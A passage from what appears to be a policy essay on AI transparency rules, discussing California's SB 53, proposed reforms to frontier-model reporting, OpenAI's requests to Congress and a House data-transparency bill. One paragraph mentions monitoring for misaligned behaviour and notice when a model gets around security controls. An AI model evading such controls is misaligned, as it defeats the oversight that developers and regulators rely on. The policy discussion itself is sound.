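An agency could combine several of these ideas by collecting figures on the same day each quarter and publishing the counts in ranges three months later. In the example, the public would learn that one developer had been between 2x and 4x, with about 10 to 18 months left. This range is wide but includes the right answer of 13 months, whereas the mean would have implied 20.

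### Proposals for reform

SB 53's supporters have never thought it was complete. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

Arnold and Llerena have the most detailed plan for changing transparency laws. They want these laws to focus less on deployment and more on models the public can't use. Companies would report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. If a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, a company could send a short notice first and the details later.

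The plan would give officials much better information. They could investigate after an incident and write rules about what reports must contain. American officials could also exchange some information with allies. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows such exchanges under confidentiality agreements. Forecasters would benefit less directly. Arnold and Llerena would let governments inform the public "where appropriate", but a cautious agency could decide that disclosure is rarely appropriate.

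The proposal to let companies anonymise and combine reports before sending them has a weakness too, because the agency couldn't check a figure with the company it came from or notice that one developer was pulling ahead. Companies should send named reports, and the agency should remove the names before publishing anything.

The power to write rules may be the most useful part of the plan. It would let an agency replace an outdated benchmark or add a question about uplift within months, without a new law. Companies would lobby the agency too, so the Legislature might want to require a few basic figures in the law itself.

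OpenAI has asked for several new duties, first in its August request to extend SB 53 and then in its September requests to Congress. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the September requests, which include common testing protocols, independent assessment, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Common tests could eventually produce comparable scores, and officials could learn about an internal model from the written notices. But none of the listed requests would require companies to publish figures about models they haven't released.

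A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, deals more directly with public information. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, it would tell the Federal Trade Commission to set transparency requirements for the data behind "high-impact" models. Developers would have to say where their data came from and how they trained each model. That might include training compute, depending on the commission's rules, but the bill is mainly about data, so it seems unlikely to produce a figure for coding uplift.

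California could produce a public figure with a fairly short amendment to SB 53. The amendment would need to set a common reporting date, list the required measurements, and require the Office of Emergency Services to publish the number of developers in each range. The office already has a confidential channel for the reports and must write an anonymized annual report on incidents. Congress could prevent this by passing the FRONTIER Act.
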